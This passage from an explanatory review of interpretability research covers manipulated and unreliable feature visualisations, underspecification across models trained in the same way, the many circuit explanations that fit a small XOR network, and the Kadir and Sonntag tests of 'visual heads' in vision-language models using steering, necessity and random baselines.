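For a photograph, *E* is 1, so *B* is zero and *A* equals *F*. During visualisation, *E* is 0, so *C* is zero and *A* equals *D*. The visualisation would show a donut, so a researcher would call *A* a donut detector, although it responds only to feathers in photographs.

Geirhos and colleagues used this design to swap the visualisations of all the units in the last layer of Inception-V1, a convolutional network. Its accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 percent. A second design, which needs no classifier, gave all 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 nearly identical visualisations without changing the network's accuracy.

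They also proved that, for neural networks in general, feature visualisation can't guarantee a smaller error in predicting a unit's activation than always guessing the midpoint of its range. At best, feature visualisation finds the images for which a unit is most and least active, along with those two activation values. If the activation ranges from 0 to 1, guessing 0.5 for every new image is never wrong by more than 0.5. Whatever method someone uses to predict activations from the visualisations, there is a network with the same two extremes for which the prediction is wrong by at least half the range on some image. This holds even if the unit's activation is known to be a convex function of the pixels.

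This worst-case result proves that misleading networks exist, but not that ordinary training produces them. Training only on photographs would not obviously lead a network to develop a detector for synthetic images. Both designs also require someone to alter the network on purpose.

The evidence about ordinary networks comes from a separate experiment on an unaltered Inception-V1. Geirhos and colleagues compared the activations for each class's visualisation with those for photographs of the same class. On their scale, 1 is the typical similarity between two photographs of the same class, and 0 is the typical similarity between photographs of different classes. The similarity was close to 0 in the first two thirds of the layers and rose in the last third. In those earlier layers, the activations for an airplane visualisation resembled those for airplane photographs about as little as the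 activations for a pizza photograph would.

Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisations don't explain how networks process natural images. Their experiment gives good reason for doubt, but it covers only the output units and compares whole layers at a time. A visualisation with correctly shaped wings and strange colours might score badly because the colours affect many units, even though the wings would still be informative. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to form hypotheses but not to confirm them.

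### Models with equal accuracy can behave differently

Even a correct explanation of one model may not apply to another trained in the same way. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on new data of the same kind as the training data.

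An invented test set of 1,000 photographs of cows and camels shows how this can happen.

| Photographs | Model that uses only shape | Model that uses only background |
|---|---|---|
| 980 where both cues are right | 980 correct | 980 correct |
| 10 where only the background is right | 0 correct | 10 correct |
| 10 where only the shape is right | 10 correct | 0 correct |
| Total | 990 correct | 990 correct |
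| 100 new photographs of cows on beaches | 100 correct | 0 correct |

The test set can't distinguish the two models, and if the training photographs have the same mix, training doesn't favor either one. The model it produces may then depend on something arbitrary, such as the random seed, the number that determines the network's initial weights.

D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a conflict between the training data and the intended use. Their example of a conflict is a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on ink marks that doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The ink might reflect information that isn't visible in the picture, so a model would have to use it to reach the best possible accuracy on such data. In that case, every well-trained copy should have the same fault. With underspecification, a model without the fault could do equally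 well, and only some copies will have it. D'Amour and colleagues found such differences in computer vision, medical imaging, language and health records, even between models that differed only in their random seeds.

Training several copies of a model helps test an inferred cause. If every copy fails on images of cows on beaches, the cause probably lies in the data or in a design that makes backgrounds easy to learn. If only some fail, the same data don't always produce the fault, so an explanation based on the data alone is incomplete. Few researchers can afford to train a large vision-language model several times, so most explanations of these models' errors are based on a single copy of each model.

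### One network can fit many explanations

Studying a single network doesn't guarantee a single explanation either. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* demonstrates this with a network small enough to search exhaustively. It has two inputs, two hidden layers of three units each, and one output. It computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs *a* and *b* is 1. There are several ways to compute this, including

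(*a* or *b*) and not (*a* and *b*)

(*a* and not *b*) or (*b* and not *a*)

Both procedures give the same output for all four possible inputs. Explaining the network means saying which procedure it uses and which units carry out each step.

A common strategy is to find the relevant part of the network and then interpret it. In one study, researchers ran every possible subnetwork on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each, they looked for ways to label the units as logic gates that were consistent with the units' activations, and found an average of 536 labelings per subnetwork, or 45,543 in total.

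The other strategy starts with a procedure and searches for units that match its intermediate steps. To test a match, the researchers changed an intermediate result in the procedure, made the corresponding change in the network and checked that the outputs still agreed. They tried two procedures and found 159 matches that passed every test, including some for each procedure. Passing every test therefore did not narrow the explanation to one mechanism.

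The problem grew with the size of the network. When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 subnetworks that worked.

These counts may exaggerate the problem for real vision models. XOR has only four distinct inputs, apart from noise, so a wrong explanation has few chances to fail. The number of explanations fell as the network was trained on more logic functions at once, up to about four, which suggests that richer tasks rule some explanations out. The study also counts two explanations as incompatible if they place the same procedure in different units.

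When several explanations fit a model, whether an engineer needs to choose between them depends on what the explanation is for. If sand causes the "camel" answer in all of them, the engineer can collect more photographs of cows on beaches without knowing which units respond to sand. The choice matters more to someone who wants to disable the attention heads responsible, since those heads may differ from one explanation to another.

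### Steering, necessity and random heads

Kadir and Sonntag (2026), in *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, measured how much the choice of heads depends on the search method in a full-sized VLM. Researchers often look for "visual heads" by ranking attention heads according to how much attention they pay to the relevant part of an image:

score = average attention from the source positions to the target region

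Kadir and Sonntag varied the type of question, the source positions (the tokens whose attention they measured) and the pictures. The questions either gave a position ("What is happening in the third panel from the left?") or named an object ("Find the truck."). The source was the last token of the prompt, the words of the question or the words of the answer. The pictures were comic panels or photographs. This gave 2 × 3 × 2 = 12 sets of 100 heads, and each set contained about 9 percent of the heads in Qwen3-VL-8B.

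| What changed | Heads in common, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Nothing (two random halves of the same data) | 96–99 |
| Pictures | 84 (median) |
| Type of question | 55 (median) |
| Source of attention | 49 (median) |

Two random sets would share about nine heads, so an overlap of 49 is far above chance. But two research groups trying to identify a model's visual heads could agree on only half of them if they measured attention from different tokens.

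Kadir and Sonntag then tested what the heads do. Their steering test asks whether redirecting the heads' attention can change the answer. The model sees four photographs in a grid and chooses which of four things is shown. The researchers direct the heads either to the photograph with the right answer or to another one:

steering score = P(right answer, heads directed to it) − P(right answer, heads directed elsewhere)

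Their necessity test asks whether the model needs the heads. It stops the heads from attending to the image and compares the loss on an image that shows the answer with the loss on an unrelated image:

necessity score = (drop in P(right answer), matching image) − (drop in P(right answer), unrelated image)

A set of heads can pass one test and fail the other. If other heads carry the same information, the set may be unnecessary even though redirecting it changes the answer. A set may also be necessary but too weak to change the answer by itself.

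The table shows four of the 12 sets, all found with photographs. Random sets with the same number of heads from each layer, drawn for comparison, had average necessity scores close to zero.

| Question and source | Steering score | Average steering score of random sets | Necessity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object, question words | 0.148 | 0.147 | 0.126 |
| Object, last token | −0.132 | 0.257 | −0.002 |
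| Position, question words | 0.169 | −0.056 | 0.036 |
| Position, last token | 0.159 | 0.092 | −0.002 |

Heads found from the question words were more necessary than those found from the last token. None of the 12 sets steered the answer significantly better than random heads. Four of the 20 random sets drawn for comparison with the set in the third row steered at least as well as it did, although it seems to steer much better than the random average. Individual random sets ranged from −0.34 to 0.84 across the experiment.

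#### Why one random set isn't enough

Two earlier studies of visual heads each used a single random set. With steering scores this variable, a discovered set that scores 0.15 could look impressive or useless depending on which random set the researchers happened to draw. Kadir and Sonntag instead rank each set among many random ones. If *b* of *R* random sets do at least as well, then

*p* = (*b* + 1) / (*R* + 1)

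With 20 random sets, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048. That is just low enough for a single test, but testing 12 sets makes it more likely that at least one will get a low p-value by chance. A standard correction requires the lowest p-value to be below about 0.05/12, or 0.0042. They therefore drew 250 random sets for the two most promising sets, which allows a p-value as low as 1/251, or 0.0040. Both sets had higher necessity scores than all 250 random sets. They came from questions that name an object, with attention measured from the question words.

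Random sets don't rule out every other explanation, because disabling almost any important component can damage a model. Kadir and Sonntag therefore also blocked the image from whole layers, from heads that mainly attend to text, and from up to 400 random heads. None of these scored above 0.025 for necessity. The 100 heads that attend most to the image scored −0.002, so a head's attention to an image is poor evidence that the answer depends on it.

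"Necessary" is still a strong word for these results. Blocking the set with the highest score lowered the average probability of the right answer from 0.995 to 0.883, so the model could usually answer correctly without it. The effect was larger on a grid of four photographs. Blocking a set of heads' access to just the photograph containing the answer caused up to 53 percent of the loss caused by greying out that photograph.

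#### How hard to steer

The steering result depends on the strength of the intervention. Kadir and Sonntag kept the default setting of an earlier study, which adds 10,000 to the attention scores of the chosen photograph and subtracts 10,000 from those of the rest of the image. Attention weights grow exponentially with these scores, so the heads then attend only to the chosen photograph. The intervention was meant to shift attention within the image, but it also removes attention from the text, including the question.

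A weaker intervention avoids most of this. Suppose a head gives 5 percent of its attention to the chosen photograph, 5 percent to the rest of the image and 90 percent to text. Adding 3 to the photograph's attention scores multiplies its share by about 20, and subtracting 3 from the scores for the rest of the image divides that share by about 20. After rescaling, the photograph has 53 percent of the attention and the text has 47 percent.

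In a small pilot at this strength, the two sets with the highest necessity scores had steering scores of 0.87 and 0.79, higher than all five random sets drawn for each. With only five random sets, *p* can't be below 1/6, so the pilot doesn't establish that these heads steer the answer better than random ones. But it makes it quite likely that some of them do, and that the earlier lack of a difference came from the crude intervention.

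The necessity result also appeared, though less strongly, in two other Qwen models. It appeared in five further models too, but those tests compared each discovered set with only one random set. This is less of a problem here because the necessity scores of random sets vary so little. In one of the five, Qwen3.5-9B, heads found from the last token were about as necessary as those found from the question words, so the best place to measure attention may differ between models.
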